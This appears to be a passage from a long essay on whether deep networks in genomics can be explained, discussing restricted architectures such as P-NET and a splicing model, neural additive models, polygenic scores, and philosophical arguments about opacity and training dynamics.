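Earthquake researchers used a network similarly in 2018. It predicted where aftershocks would occur with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the existing theory. The researchers then compared its predictions with known physical quantities and found three that accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. Geophysicists can use physics and further data to judge whether those quantities belong in a theory of aftershocks, regardless of how the network works internally.

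Biologists can test a claim about a cell by experiment, though they can't prove it like a theorem. If researchers use AlphaGenome to choose ten variants from a list of thousands, and a laboratory then edits each one into cells and measures the result, the conclusions rest on the measurements. A poor choice of variants would waste time and money, but it wouldn't make the conclusions wrong. It could also cause the researchers to miss important variants without ever finding out.

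This approach works only where someone can do the experiment. Laboratories can test only a tiny share of the predictions in *AlphaGenome Atlas* in the relevant cell types. When a patient has a variant that nobody has studied, the prediction may be the only evidence about it. The doctor then needs a reason to trust that particular prediction, and a good average score across genes is not enough. Enformer also had a good average score, but a third of its significant predictions about differences between people were in the wrong direction.

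## Can a network be built so that it can be explained?

A doctor might trust a network's prediction about a patient's variant more if they could follow how the network got from the DNA to the prediction. One way to make this possible is to restrict the network's design before training, so that its parts have known meanings or combine in a simple way. *Critical assessment in the age of AI* explains that biologists want models they can understand even when the scores are good, because they can check a model's reasoning against what they already know and because the purpose of much biological research is to find mechanisms. But every restriction also rules out some functions that an ordinary network could learn.

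### Wiring a network like a cell

DCell predicts how well yeast grows after some of its genes are deleted. *Using deep learning to model the hierarchical structure and function of a cell* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2018) describes its structure, which follows a catalogue of 2,526 cell subsystems, with smaller subsystems belonging to larger ones. Each subsystem has its own group of units, which take input only from the subsystems it contains and send output only to the subsystems it belongs to. The Ideker Lab, which built DCell, trained it on about 12 million measurements of yeast, usually with two genes deleted, and reports significant gains in accuracy over earlier methods. Ma and colleagues found that 484 subsystems, about a fifth of the total, accounted for 80% of the importance for predicting growth.

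P-NET applies the same idea to prostate cancer. Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery*, trained it to tell from a tumour's DNA whether the tumour is a primary one or has spread and stopped responding to hormone treatment. For each gene, the network takes three inputs, which record whether the gene is mutated, has extra copies or is missing. They feed a unit for that gene. Gene units feed units for pathways, which are sets of genes that work together on one task, and pathway units feed units for broader processes. Each of these layers computes

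$y = \tanh\bigl((M * W)^{\mathsf{T}} x + b\bigr)$

where $\tanh$ is an S-shaped step that keeps each unit between −1 and 1. $W$ holds the weights, and $M$ is a table of the same size with a 1 for every connection listed in a database of pathways and a 0 everywhere else. The symbol $*$ multiplies the two tables entry by entry, so a 0 removes a connection whatever value training gives its weight.

P-NET has about 71,000 weights. A fully connected network with the same units would have over 270 million, about 256 million of them between the 27,687 inputs and the 9,229 gene units.

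Elmarakeby and colleagues had data on 1,013 tumours and set some aside for testing. P-NET classified 83% of the test tumours correctly, with an AUROC of 0.93. Always answering "primary" would be correct for 67% of the full set. On tumours from two other studies, P-NET correctly classified 73% of the primary ones and 80% of those that had spread. An unrestricted network with the same number of weights did worse on average, but the difference was statistically significant only when the training set had 500 tumours or fewer. The wiring seems to help most when data are scarce, because the network doesn't have to learn which genes belong together from a few hundred tumours.

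The network also identified a gene worth testing, *MDM4*, which can suppress the tumour-blocking gene *TP53*. Disabling *MDM4* in the laboratory slowed the growth of prostate cancer cells. A drug that blocks the MDM4 protein and a related protein worked better on cells with normal *TP53* than on cells with mutated *TP53*.

A P-NET unit does not necessarily measure the process it is labelled with. A unit labelled "cell cycle" can use only genes from that pathway, but training picks whatever weights best separate the two kinds of tumour, whether or not the unit's value then reflects how active the cell cycle is. Nobody can read the network's rule from its 71,000 weights either, so to find out which units mattered, Elmarakeby and colleagues had to use DeepLIFT, an attribution method that compares each unit's activity with a reference. P-NET was designed to be readable, but explaining it still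 depended on attribution scores, which have the problems described earlier.

Extra copies also tend to span a long stretch of chromosome, so neighbouring genes gain copies together and the data can't fully separate their effects. The network's wiring then influences which of these genes scores highest. Elmarakeby and colleagues found that extra copies in tumours that had spread were concentrated around *MDM4*, but they think the gene's place in the pathways also raised its score. For another gene, *EIF3E*, they suggest that the wiring may account for most of the score.

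### Importance that comes from the wiring

In *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023) retrained P-NET 50 times on the same data, changing only the random starting values. The predictions were about equally good each time. Many importance scores stayed similar, but others changed, and in two of the layers the most important unit in the published network ranked second in the retrained ones. They also retrained DTox, a network for predicting whether chemicals are toxic. Correlations between the importance scores of different copies ranged from 0.98 to −0.98, so some copies had nearly opposite scores.

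Averaging over many copies deals with this kind of randomness, but it can't remove an error that every copy shares. To look for one, Esser-Skala and Fortelny made artificial data in which every gene was altered in every tumour that had spread and in none of the primary ones. Each gene was a perfect predictor, so no unit had better information than any other. Yet the same units scored much higher than the others in every run.

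For example, suppose one unit takes input from ten genes and another from one gene, with every weight 0.1 and every input 1. The first unit receives a total of 1 and the second 0.1. After the $\tanh$ step, their values are 0.76 and 0.10, so the first looks nearly eight times as important, although both carry the same information.

They then tried the opposite case, labelling real tumours "primary" or "spread" at random so that there was nothing to learn. The scores were again consistent between copies, and their correlation with the scores from the real labels was 0.48. P-NET already corrected for units with exceptionally many direct connections, but this wasn't enough because the scores depended more on how many other units could reach a unit through any number of steps.

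Esser-Skala and Fortelny propose training many copies of the network with the real labels and many with shuffled ones, averaging the scores in each set, and subtracting the shuffled average from the real one. After this correction, *AR*, the gene for the receptor that hormone treatment targets, kept a high score, and *MDM4* also stayed above zero. *TP53* fell below zero, although it is an established driver of prostate cancer. The corrected score measures only how far a gene's importance score exceeds what the wiring would produce anyway, so a well-connected gene can score low and still matter in the disease.

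Esser-Skala and Fortelny also trained P-NET separately on four types of cancer. The raw scores for different cancers correlated at 0.55 to 0.83, and the corrected scores at −0.02 to 0.47. They conclude that the corrected scores are more specific to each cancer. They may be, but subtraction would also remove some importance that several cancers really share, so a lower correlation doesn't prove that the explanation is better. The case against the raw scores is much stronger, because they stay high when there is nothing to learn. The two researchers reviewed 25 biology-based models and found only one whose designers had trained it repeatedly and only one whose designers had run a comparison with shuffled labels.

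### Adding up the signals for splicing

Another option is to let the network discover its own patterns but restrict how it combines them. Liao, Sudarshan and Regev (2023) of New York University applied this approach to splicing in *Deciphering RNA splicing logic with interpretable machine learning*. A cell sometimes keeps an exon in the finished RNA and sometimes skips it, and their network uses the exon's sequence to predict how often the cell keeps it.

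The researchers designed the data as carefully as the network. They made over 300,000 artificial genes that differed only in the middle exon, which had 70 random letters. They put the genes into human cells and counted how much of the resulting RNA included that exon. Natural exons also encode proteins and are surrounded by different sequences, which would make it harder to tell what controls splicing.

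The network slides 40 short filters, six letters wide, and 16 long ones, 30 letters wide, along the exon. The long filters also receive a computer prediction of how the RNA folds. Half the filters can only favour inclusion and the other half can only favour skipping. Each filter produces a strength at each position, which is never negative, and the network computes

$\Delta = \text{total inclusion strength} - \text{total skipping strength}$

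A final curve turns $\Delta$ into a percentage. Judging by their sizes, the filters and the adjustments for position have about 9,200 parameters, or 49,000 times fewer than AlphaGenome.

For any exon, a user can draw the strengths as two stacks of bars and see which patterns produced the prediction. For example, a hypothetical exon might have an inclusion strength of 5 and a skipping strength of 8, with one pattern contributing 6 of the 8. If the final curve is $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, then $\Delta = -3$ and the network predicts 5% inclusion. Removing the pattern changes $\Delta$ to 3 and the prediction to 95%. If the inclusion strength were 15 instead, removing the same pattern would change the prediction only from 99.9% to nearly 100%. The strengths add up exactly in both cases, and the effects differ because of the curve. SQUID's surrogate uses a curve for the same purpose, but it only imitates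 a network, whereas this network actually calculates its predictions from these strengths.

Liao and colleagues also trained two unrestricted networks on the same data, one of them a transformer. Both did better than an older method that scores short sequences, and the restricted network was about as accurate as the two unrestricted ones. The restricted network also did well on other laboratories' measurements of different exons in different cell lines, after the researchers adjusted one number for each dataset.

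Earlier studies had suggested that splicing depends on hundreds of separate signals, but this network needed only a short list. The list is short partly because the researchers penalised strength during training and, among the accurate versions, favoured those that needed fewer active filters per exon. Even so, the network's accuracy suggests that the list leaves out little that the unrestricted networks had found.

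Most of the filters matched known binding sites for splicing proteins, but two that favoured skipping matched nothing familiar. One responded to a small stem loop, where the RNA folds back and pairs with itself over five to seven letters. The other responded to long stretches with hardly any G. Both reappeared when Liao and colleagues retrained the network with different random starts and data splits.

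They tested the stem loop by changing letters that pair with each other. If a G pairs with a C, changing the G to a C or the C to a G breaks the pair, but making both changes restores it with the letters swapped. In one of the artificial exons, which the network predicted the cell would skip, either change alone made the cell include the exon much more often, while both together brought back the skipping. The same happened in four other exons. The double change alters more letters than either single change but has almost no effect, so the shape must matter and not the letters themselves. In the stretches without G, changing a single C to a G increased inclusion in all four exons tested.

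These experiments confirm the patterns but don't show how they cause skipping. Liao and colleagues suggest that an unknown protein may recognise the patterns, or that the patterns may change the distance between the two ends of the exon. The network is also limited to one short region in one setting. Two distant patterns can affect each other only through the final curve, so the network couldn't represent a pattern that favours inclusion when paired with one distant pattern and skipping when paired with another. Splicing also changes with the proteins present in each type of cell, and Liao and colleagues expect that covering this will require new data and new networks.

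### One curve for each input variable

A neural additive model goes further and gives every input variable a small network of its own. The model adds up their outputs:

$f(x) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$

Each $f_i$ depends on a single number, so a user can plot it as a curve and read off the variable's contribution. Changing $x_1$ has the same effect on the total whatever the values of the other variables. The effect of changing two variables is therefore always the sum of the effects of changing each one alone, so nobody has to test combinations. For a sequence of a million DNA letters, the effects of the 3 million single changes would be enough to calculate the effects of all 4.5 trillion double changes.

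An additive network also avoids the nested search that makes the smallest sufficient reason so hard to find in an ordinary network. The lowest total that the free variables can produce is the sum of the lowest points of their curves, so one can rank the variables and fix them in order, as for a perceptron. Finding the lowest point of each curve takes computation that a perceptron doesn't need, because its weights show directly how far each variable could lower the total.

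*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* solves this with a verifier. The method encloses each curve's lowest value in a range, then halves the ranges until they are narrow enough to rank the variables. A binary search then finds how many of the top variables must stay fixed. With 1,000 variables, this search takes about ten checks of the full network, compared with $2^{1{,}000}$ for trying every set. The ranking still requires work on all 1,000 curves, but each is a small problem, and separate processors can handle them in parallel.

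The table compares the new method with an older one that drops variables one at a time, starting with those the output is least sensitive to.

| Dataset | Variables in the reason, new / older | Time, new / older |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 / 16.3 | 36 s / 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 / 3.8 | 133 s / 408 s |
| Home-equity loans | 5.6 / 9.5 | 318 s / 250 s |

The gain is large on the breast cancer dataset. On the credit dataset, though, the reasons are hardly any shorter, and on the home-equity loan dataset the new method is slower. All three datasets are small tables, and the guarantee covers only inputs within a chosen distance of the original input.

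Looking at the curves isn't a safe substitute for the verifier. When Bassan and his co-authors estimated each curve from 1,000 evenly spaced points, only 31% of the resulting reasons for credit and 25% of those for home-equity loans were really sufficient. A curve can dip between two sampled points, and a user who relies on the graph would miss the dip.

An additive network can't represent rules in which the effect of one variable depends on another. Like a single weighted sum, it can't compute "exactly one of the two". Adding a yes-or-no threshold at the end doesn't help, because the outputs for "neither" and "both", which should fall below the threshold, have the same total as the outputs for the two "only one" cases, which should be above it. DNA is full of rules in which one letter's effect depends on others. The letter T at position 500,000 may complete a binding site or do nothing,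 depending on the letters around it, so no single curve or value can describe its effect. The splicing network avoids this problem by adding up the outputs of filters that read 6 or 30 letters at once. A purely additive network is better suited to variables that are meaningful on their own, such as a patient's age or blood pressure.

### A plain sum with a million weights

Even the simplest form can be too big to read. A polygenic score estimates a person's inherited tendency towards a disease or trait as

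$S = \sum_j w_j x_j$

where $x_j$ is the number of copies of variant $j$ that the person carries (0, 1 or 2) and $w_j$ is a fixed weight. There are no layers or hidden units, and no variant's effect depends on another. Someone with two copies of a variant whose weight is 0.02 and one copy of a variant whose weight is −0.01 gets 0.03 from the two together. But a score can include a million variants. Reading the weights at one per second would take eleven and a half days without sleep, and a reader who reached the end would not remember the beginning.

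Suppose a patient asks why their score is high, and that each of a million variants raises or lowers the score by one point, independently and with equal chances. The total then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 1{,}000$ points, so a score of 2,000 is in roughly the top 2%. A person with that score has 501,000 variants that raise it and 499,000 that lower it, while an average person has 500,000 of each. No short list of variants accounts for the difference. Real weights are unequal, and a few large ones sometimes stand out, but a score built mostly from tiny effects has the same problem.

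The sum still has a great advantage over a deep network because anyone can divide it without error. A user can replace the million terms with one subtotal per chromosome, see which chromosome contributes most, and then split that subtotal by region. The subtotals always add up to the score. However, they don't show what the variants do in the body, and a variant's weight may partly reflect the effect of a neighbour, because people inherit neighbouring variants together. The rule for calculating the score fits on one line, but a full explanation of the calculation must also include the million weights.

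### Does restricting a network cost accuracy?

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made an influential case for using restricted models, which people can read directly, when a decision has serious consequences, as in medicine or criminal justice. She argued that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that was right everywhere would make the original model unnecessary. Rao's theorem about simpler explanations is a similar result, stated in terms of program length.

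She also disputes the common belief that such models have to be less accurate. She argues that simple models often do about as well as complicated ones when the variables are meaningful in themselves and the data are well prepared. Her best-known example is a model with a few rules about age, sex and previous offences, which predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used. She expects this to be common because many different models usually fit a dataset about equally well, and a large collection of good models is likely to include a simple one. She acknowledges that finding it can be a hard computational problem.

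Wysocka, Wysocki and colleagues (2023) also argue, in *A systematic review of biologically-informed deep learning models for cancer*, that attribution can't fully make up for a network whose internal quantities have no link to biology. They warn that researchers often present a network's rediscovery of known facts as evidence that it is plausible, although even untrained networks can produce attributions that look meaningful.

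The splicing network is the best evidence from genomics for Rudin's view, because Liao and colleagues trained restricted and unrestricted networks on the same data and found comparable accuracy. Sasse and colleagues' small network, which has a single layer of filters, also predicted which genes are more active almost as well as Enformer. PrediXcan, which is a weighted sum like a polygenic score, predicted differences between people far better than Enformer. That comparison is weaker evidence, because PrediXcan was trained on many people's DNA and Enformer on the reference genome, so the difference in data may explain the result better than the difference in design.

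Models that are easier to read can also be less accurate. P-NET did better than logistic regression and decision trees, which are both easier to read. In the splicing study, the older method that scores short sequences was less accurate than the unrestricted networks, so a restriction can clearly reduce accuracy when it leaves out something that matters. Liao and colleagues avoided that loss partly because they knew enough about splicing to choose a filter length of six letters and to include RNA folding.

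Rudin's claim about meaningful variables also applies less directly to raw DNA. A single letter is more like a pixel than like a patient's age, so a restricted network must first learn useful patterns of letters, and the restrictions may prevent that. The splicing network learned such patterns with 70 letters of input and one output. AlphaGenome has to learn them from a million letters and use them to predict thousands of tracks, and it reached its accuracy on variants with none of these restrictions. A fair test of how much accuracy the restrictions lose at that scale would be to train a restricted network on AlphaGenome's data and compare the two on the same variants, as Liao and colleagues did for exons.

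## Is the opacity a limit of principle or of practice?

AlphaGenome and Evo 2 have none of the restrictions that make the splicing network readable, and some philosophers think nobody could ever work out what networks like these have learned. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) argues that it is impossible to identify the high-level rules by which a deep network turns inputs into outputs. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) gives as a reason that the network develops its own algorithm during training. That reason can't hold for every network, because the modular-addition network also developed its own algorithm, and Nanda and colleagues worked out how it adds. Anyone who thinks the task is impossible for a larger network needs to identify a more specific obstacle.

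### Four meanings of "in principle"

In a 2016 analysis summarised in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), Jenna Burrell traced opacity to three sources: scale and complexity, technical illiteracy, and corporate or state secrecy. Secrecy is not an obstacle for Evo 2, because its parameters, code and data are public, and people can overcome technical illiteracy through training.

Søgaard points out that it is easier to find out what influenced a network's decision than a person's. Suppose all of a doctor's patients with sleep apnoea, a breathing disorder, happen to have had bushy eyebrows. A new patient with bushy eyebrows who gets this diagnosis can't find out whether the eyebrows influenced it, and the doctor may not know either. If a network made the diagnosis from a photograph, one could change the eyebrows in the photograph, run the network again and record every number it computes.

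Three other obstacles are harder to dismiss.

| Possible obstacle | Does it apply to a network with public parameters? |
|---|---|
| Nobody can see the computation | No |
| No method explains every network exactly and quickly | Yes, on the usual beliefs about complexity classes, but a particular network may still be easy |
| No exact description is short enough to read | Unknown |
| No person can keep the description in mind | Yes for the list of parameters, unknown for anything shorter |

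The third row may stay unknown forever. In the early 1970s, the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that for any fixed set of axioms, there is a limit to how long a description they can be used to prove necessary. Suppose mathematicians could prove from those axioms that a particular network's function can't be computed by any program shorter than a million characters. A short program could then go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that establishes this for some network, and run that network. This program might be only a few thousand characters long, yet it would compute a function that was proved to need at least a million. So no such proof can exist if the axioms are consistent.

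Lillicrap and Kording suggested looking for a proof that trained networks have no compact description. If program length is the measure, nobody can prove that a particular network's shortest description is longer than Chaitin's limit. This limit depends on the axioms and the programming language, but it is roughly the length of a program that can search through proofs, which is far less than AlphaGenome's 900 books. The evidence that AlphaGenome has no short exact description will therefore probably always be that people have looked for one and failed. A proof might still be possible for a narrower type of description, such as a decision tree.

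### Does size alone make a network opaque?

Søgaard asked which properties of deep networks cause inference opacity and which cause training opacity. He considered five that other writers have blamed: deep networks are large, pass along continuous numbers, include non-linear steps, have parameters with no defined meaning, and learn from small batches of data in a particular order.

Søgaard starts with a model that people already consider transparent, such as a small decision tree or a small naive Bayes classifier, then adds one property and asks whether the model becomes opaque. Removing one property from a deep network wouldn't be a fair test, because its other properties might keep it opaque.

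| Property added | Inference opacity | Training opacity | Søgaard's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Yes | No | Nobody can keep a million parameters in mind, but each one in naive Bayes is still a simple statistic |
| Continuous values | No | No | Naive Bayes already uses continuous probabilities |
| Non-linear steps | No | No | Small decision trees are non-linear, and so are simple tax systems |
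| Parameters without a defined meaning | No | No | A hidden unit can be shorthand for several variables, as mass is for volume times density |
| Training in small batches | No | Yes | The result can depend on an order of examples that nobody kept |

His argument about size uses film reviews. A classifier might call a 50-word review positive because it has four positive words and two negative ones, and a 100-word review positive because it has eight positive words and four negative ones. As reviews get longer, the list of words that decided the result eventually becomes too long for anyone to hold in short-term memory. Sometimes a few words decide the result, but often no such short list exists.

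In one thought experiment about training in batches, someone draws random parameters and happens to get exactly those of a trained network. The random network and the trained one are equally hard to understand, so, according to this argument, the training history can't affect inference opacity.

One objection is that these properties might cause opacity only in combination. Søgaard replies that some deep networks lack one or more of them. He also points to online random forests, collections of decision trees that update as data arrive. They can be large, have parameters without defined meanings and learn in steps, but people consider small ones transparent. He found no small model with inference opacity and proposes, as a bold hypothesis, that none exist.

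The *AlgZoo* networks are a problem for this hypothesis because they suggest that a network can be opaque without being large. A person could read all the parameters of the largest one in 24 minutes at one per second, yet the Alignment Research Center doesn't consider it fully understood. The centre's standard is strict, though, and someone with a looser one might call more of these networks understood.

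Size alone probably doesn't always make a model opaque. A decision tree with 20 levels of yes-or-no tests has 1,048,576 possible endings, but any one prediction uses only 20 tests. A person can follow those 20 and say exactly why the tree gave its output, just as a reader can look up one word in a large dictionary without knowing the others. A naive Bayes classifier with a million variables has about as many rules as the tree, but every variable can contribute to every prediction, so its predictions are harder to trace.

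Søgaard's definition depends on whether experts can say why a model gives its outputs "in general", so he could reply that nobody can summarise the tree with a million endings. That is true, but people have a stronger complaint about deep networks. Most of a deep network's parameters can take part in any prediction, and their contributions don't simply add up as the weights in a polygenic score do. Nobody can therefore examine the parts separately, which makes size a much greater obstacle.

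### Inspecting a model piece by piece

In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli (2020) makes a similar distinction. A model is fathomable if a person can contemplate all of it at once, and intelligible if a person can inspect it, even if only piece by piece. A polygenic score with a million weights is intelligible but not fathomable. Zerilli considers the most advanced machine-learning systems neither fathomable nor readily intelligible.

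He connects intelligibility with linearity, but Søgaard objects that non-linear rules can be very simple, such as one that calls a classifier "confident" when its probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2. Søgaard also points out that deep networks can generally be translated into decision trees. He argues that if trees are intelligible, networks should be too, and that only size can explain any difference in intelligibility.

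Translating the network into a tree makes the model much longer, though. Each $\max(0, \cdot)$ unit is either on or off, and for any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is just a weighted sum. A tree can first test which units are on and then apply the right sum. Twenty units allow up to about a million patterns, and 300 units allow up to about $2 \times 10^{90}$, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The network is compact because all these cases share the same units, and this sharing also makes it hard to inspect piece by piece. Zerilli's distinction is therefore still useful if intelligibility depends on whether the parts can be understood separately, rather than on linearity.

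### What the network has found in the data

The philosopher Florian Boge distinguishes opacity about how a network learns from opacity about what it has learned, meaning the patterns in the data that its success depends on. According to Greif, Boge considers the second kind specific to machine learning. Unlike the programmers of a weather simulation, the designers of a deep network usually give meanings only to its inputs and outputs, not to the parameters in between.

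Boge argues that the two kinds of opacity are independent because researchers can study each without the other. In one of his examples, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured how much information each layer carried about the input and the correct output during training. Their inputs were dots on a sphere that could stand for almost anything, so the study was only about how the network learned.

In the other example, Chang and colleagues learned what neural networks relied on without examining their parameters. They trained networks to recognise a hypothetical particle in simulated physics data, reweighted the data to remove the information about one physical quantity, and checked whether the network could still recognise the particle. For one version of the particle, removing the information about mass made the network fail. For another, the network still had some success until they also removed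 the information about a quantity related to the particles' directions.

A biologist could do something similar by scrambling every binding site for a particular protein and measuring how much worse a network's predictions become. But this works only for patterns that someone has thought to remove. The physicists used simulated data, so they already knew which quantities might matter. Boge is more concerned about real discoveries, where the important pattern may not match any existing concept. Some of Geneformer's highly connected unlabeled features could be examples.

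A missing concept may still be developed. Boge mentions Michael Faraday's idea of magnetic lines of force, which took two decades to develop fully and later contributed to the theory of electromagnetism. However, there may be no concept to find. A network could rely on thousands of weak patterns that have nothing in common, and describing what it had learned would then require a long list.

### Can tools change what a person is able to understand?

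Essential opacity depends on the agent's nature, so it matters whether the agent's tools count as part of the agent. Few people can multiply two 20-digit numbers in their heads, but most can do it on paper. On Greif's reading, a pencil is a realistic way around that limit, so the multiplication is not essentially opaque to someone who has one.

Good notation can help with networks too. Hundreds of units in the modular-addition network are unreadable as lists of weights, but formulas with sines and cosines describe them simply. This worked because the units followed a regular pattern, but no notation can shorten a list of unrelated facts much.

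People can also divide the work. If 900 people each read one of the 900 books of AlphaGenome's parameters, they could finish in a day, but none of them would know how the parameters work together. Creel quotes Humphreys's description of computations so fast and complex that "no human or group of humans" can in practice reproduce or understand them.

Mathematicians succeeded in classifying the finite simple groups, with a proof of over 10,000 pages by about 100 authors. They could divide the work because a proof consists of smaller results, and one author can use another's result without repeating its proof. A trained network doesn't come divided in this way. Researchers who look for features and circuits are trying to find suitable divisions, but so far the features they find depend partly on the autoencoder they use.

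Software already traces effects between features and proves that small circuits match their networks, but people still have to work out what those features and circuits compute.

An AI system might also write the descriptions itself. A person who studied each of the 82,525 features from Geneformer for five minutes would need about 6,900 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work. Many copies of an AI system could divide that work between them. Making the descriptions reliable is harder. Suppose each description has a 95% chance of being correct, independently of the others, and an explanation of one prediction uses 20 of them. The chance that all 20 are correct is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%.

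The descriptions would therefore need testing. An automated interpreter would have to look at where each feature is active and also design and run experiments on it, like the ones that showed the label "prophage" was too narrow.

A short, accurate description that people could read would count as a full explanation even if an AI system found it. The case is less clear for a description that only another AI system could follow. Under Humphreys's definition, the network might then be transparent to the AI system and opaque to us. Greif contrasts this with Beisbart's approach, which defines opacity by how hard it is for humans to know and understand why a result came about. A full explanation, as defined at the start, must also be one a person can follow, so a description that only machines could follow would not qualify.

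It would also be hard to tell whether the AI system understood the network. Predicting the outputs wouldn't be enough, since a copy of AlphaGenome can predict AlphaGenome's outputs perfectly. A better test would be to ask the system to change the parameters so that they correct one specific error, such as Enformer's mistake about *GSTM3*, without affecting predictions for other genes. People could check the result without following the system's reasoning. Success would be good evidence that the system had learned something useful about the network, but people still wouldn't know what it had learned.

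Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, notes that language models lack insight into their own inner workings either. His main concern is whether the person responsible for a decision can trace the steps behind it in time. After a plane crash, investigators can use the flight recorder and the wreckage to work out what went wrong, and Schliesser says language models have no equivalent. One reader commented that, as far as anyone knows, no auditor could ever trace how a language model produced its outputs, but Schliesser did not want to rule out future progress.

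Recording the internal activity of an open network such as Evo 2 is easier than explaining it. Plane crash investigators have flight recordings, but they also know what an engine is for and how it normally behaves. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about most of Evo 2's internal activity.

### Computations that may have no shortcut

An explanation might also be impossible in principle because of what Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, calls *computational irreducibility*. He argues that for many computations, nobody can find the result much faster than by carrying out all the steps. His best-known example, Rule 30, uses a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. At each step, if a cell and its right neighbour are both 0, the cell takes its left neighbour's value. Otherwise it takes the opposite of that value.

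Starting from a single 1, the values of the middle cell are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, and they continue without any obvious regularity. Wolfram suspects there is no quick way to find the millionth value, and in 2019 he offered a prize for settling whether there is. But some facts about the whole row are easy to predict. The pattern grows by one cell on each side at every step, so after a million steps it is 2,000,001 cells wide.

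A process can also be very sensitive to its starting point without being irreducible. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, use the example of a simple population model:

$x_{n+1} = 4x_n(1 - x_n)$

After ten steps, a starting value of 0.51 gives 0.530, while 0.52 gives 0.996. This looks unpredictable, but there is an exact shortcut:

$x_n = \sin^2(2^n\theta), \quad \text{where } \sin^2\theta = x_0$

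In the long run, for almost every starting value, one third of the results are below ¼, one third are between ¼ and ¾, and one third are above ¾. Someone can rely on these proportions without knowing the starting value precisely.

If a deep network were irreducible, no exact method could produce its predictions much faster than running it. People could still run it, which takes AlphaGenome less than a second. Nobody has shown that any trained biological network is irreducible. Some evidence suggests that shorter approximate methods exist, since AlphaGenome's designers trained one network to reproduce the predictions of several teacher networks. Even if an exact shortcut is impossible, a simple description might still capture most of what a network does, as SQUID's surrogate did when it accounted for 86% of the variation around one DNA sequence.

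*Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* points out that idealised scientific models misrepresent the things they describe but can still provide real understanding. Zerilli similarly argues that incomplete but easily interpreted explanations of AI decisions are often enough to assess those decisions. These are good reasons to value approximate explanations, but a description that is right about most sequences may still be wrong about a patient's rare variant.

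### Can anyone explain how training produced the parameters?

Training is a better candidate for irreducibility than a single prediction, because it is a very long series of steps that each depend on the last. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) calls the training procedure transparent, since plenty of code is public and students often write their own versions in a first course. But someone can know the procedure without knowing why it produced a particular set of parameters.

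A model with one parameter can show why the order of the data matters. Suppose the parameter starts at 0, and each training example moves it halfway towards that example's target. There are two examples, with targets of 1 and 0. If the 1 comes first, the parameter goes to 0.5 and then to 0.25. If the 0 comes first, it stays at 0 and then goes to 0.5. The results differ even though the data, the code and the starting value are the same.

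Søgaard concludes that even a network with two parameters has training opacity, because its developers usually don't keep the order of the examples. He accepts that the process would be accessible to someone who had the full history. In this small example, the history is two lines long and explains the result completely. The opacity therefore comes from the missing record rather than from training in steps itself.

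For a large network, a record of every training update would be enormous. One saved copy of the larger Evo 2 model is 80 gigabytes, so saving it after each of, say, 100,000 updates would take eight petabytes, eight times as much as *AlphaGenome Atlas*. Developers could instead save the random seed and the order of the data and repeat the run when needed, as long as the hardware rounded every number the same way each time.

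Stein and Raidl argue that even a complete record wouldn't be enough. They define learning opacity more broadly than Søgaard, as a lack of understanding of how the parameters change during training, and trace it to three properties. Training is sensitive to how developers choose the starting weights. It involves feedback, because each weight's correction depends on all the other weights, which are changing too. It is also sensitive to the data and their order. Removing these properties would fundamentally change how networks learn, so Stein and Raidl conclude that some sources of opacity may be irreducible.

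Their evidence shows that training is sensitive, but also that researchers can learn to predict some of the effects. For example, they cite a 2015 experiment in which He and colleagues found that a network learned with one method of choosing random starting weights but not with an older one. The two methods differed only in how widely the weights varied. He and colleagues could explain the failure. A $\max(0, \cdot)$ unit removes the negative half of its inputs, so under the older method the average squared size of the signal halves at each layer. After 30 layers, it is about a billionth of its original value. Doubling the variance of the starting weights cancels this effect, and developers now commonly use that rule.

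Stein and Raidl also cite Koh and Liang, who changed a network's answers for 16 of 30 test images by invisibly altering one training image. Koh and Liang found that alteration with a method for calculating how training examples influence predictions, so they could predict part of what training would do, even though someone looking at the image could not. Søgaard warns that such calculations are generally unreliable. Two networks with different random starts can depend on different examples even if they receive the same data in the same order.

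*The Opacity of Descent*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, makes a stronger claim. It argues that training is "structurally resistant to predictive intuition", and that researchers can't foresee what kind of solution it will find, only understand it afterwards. The "edge of stability", one of the phenomena the paper discusses, provides some evidence against this claim.

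To see what this edge is, suppose the error is $\frac{1}{2}aw^2$, where $w$ is a parameter and $a$ measures how sharply the error curves. With a step size of $\eta$, each update multiplies $w$ by $1 - \eta a$. If $\eta$ is 0.1 and $a$ is 15, this factor is −0.5, so $w$ jumps from side to side but gets closer to the minimum at zero. If $a$ is 25, the factor is −1.5 and $w$ gets further away each time. The edge is at $a = 2/\eta$, which is 20 here.

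Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported in 2021 that when deep networks train on all their data at once, the sharpest curvature typically rises to about this limit and then stays near it, while the error continues to fall, though unevenly. Older theory didn't predict this, but researchers can now often estimate the solution's sharpest curvature from the step size alone. In *How Does Gradient Descent Work?* (2025), Cohen concludes that existing optimisation theory doesn't apply to deep learning but that a different kind is possible. The behaviour is more complicated when networks train on small random batches, as networks trained on biological data do.

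Modular addition is another example. Researchers discovered the circle method only after a network had learned it, which fits the claim that understanding comes afterwards. But if McCracken and colleagues are right that the different solutions are versions of one algorithm, researchers can now predict roughly what the next network will learn, though not its parameters.

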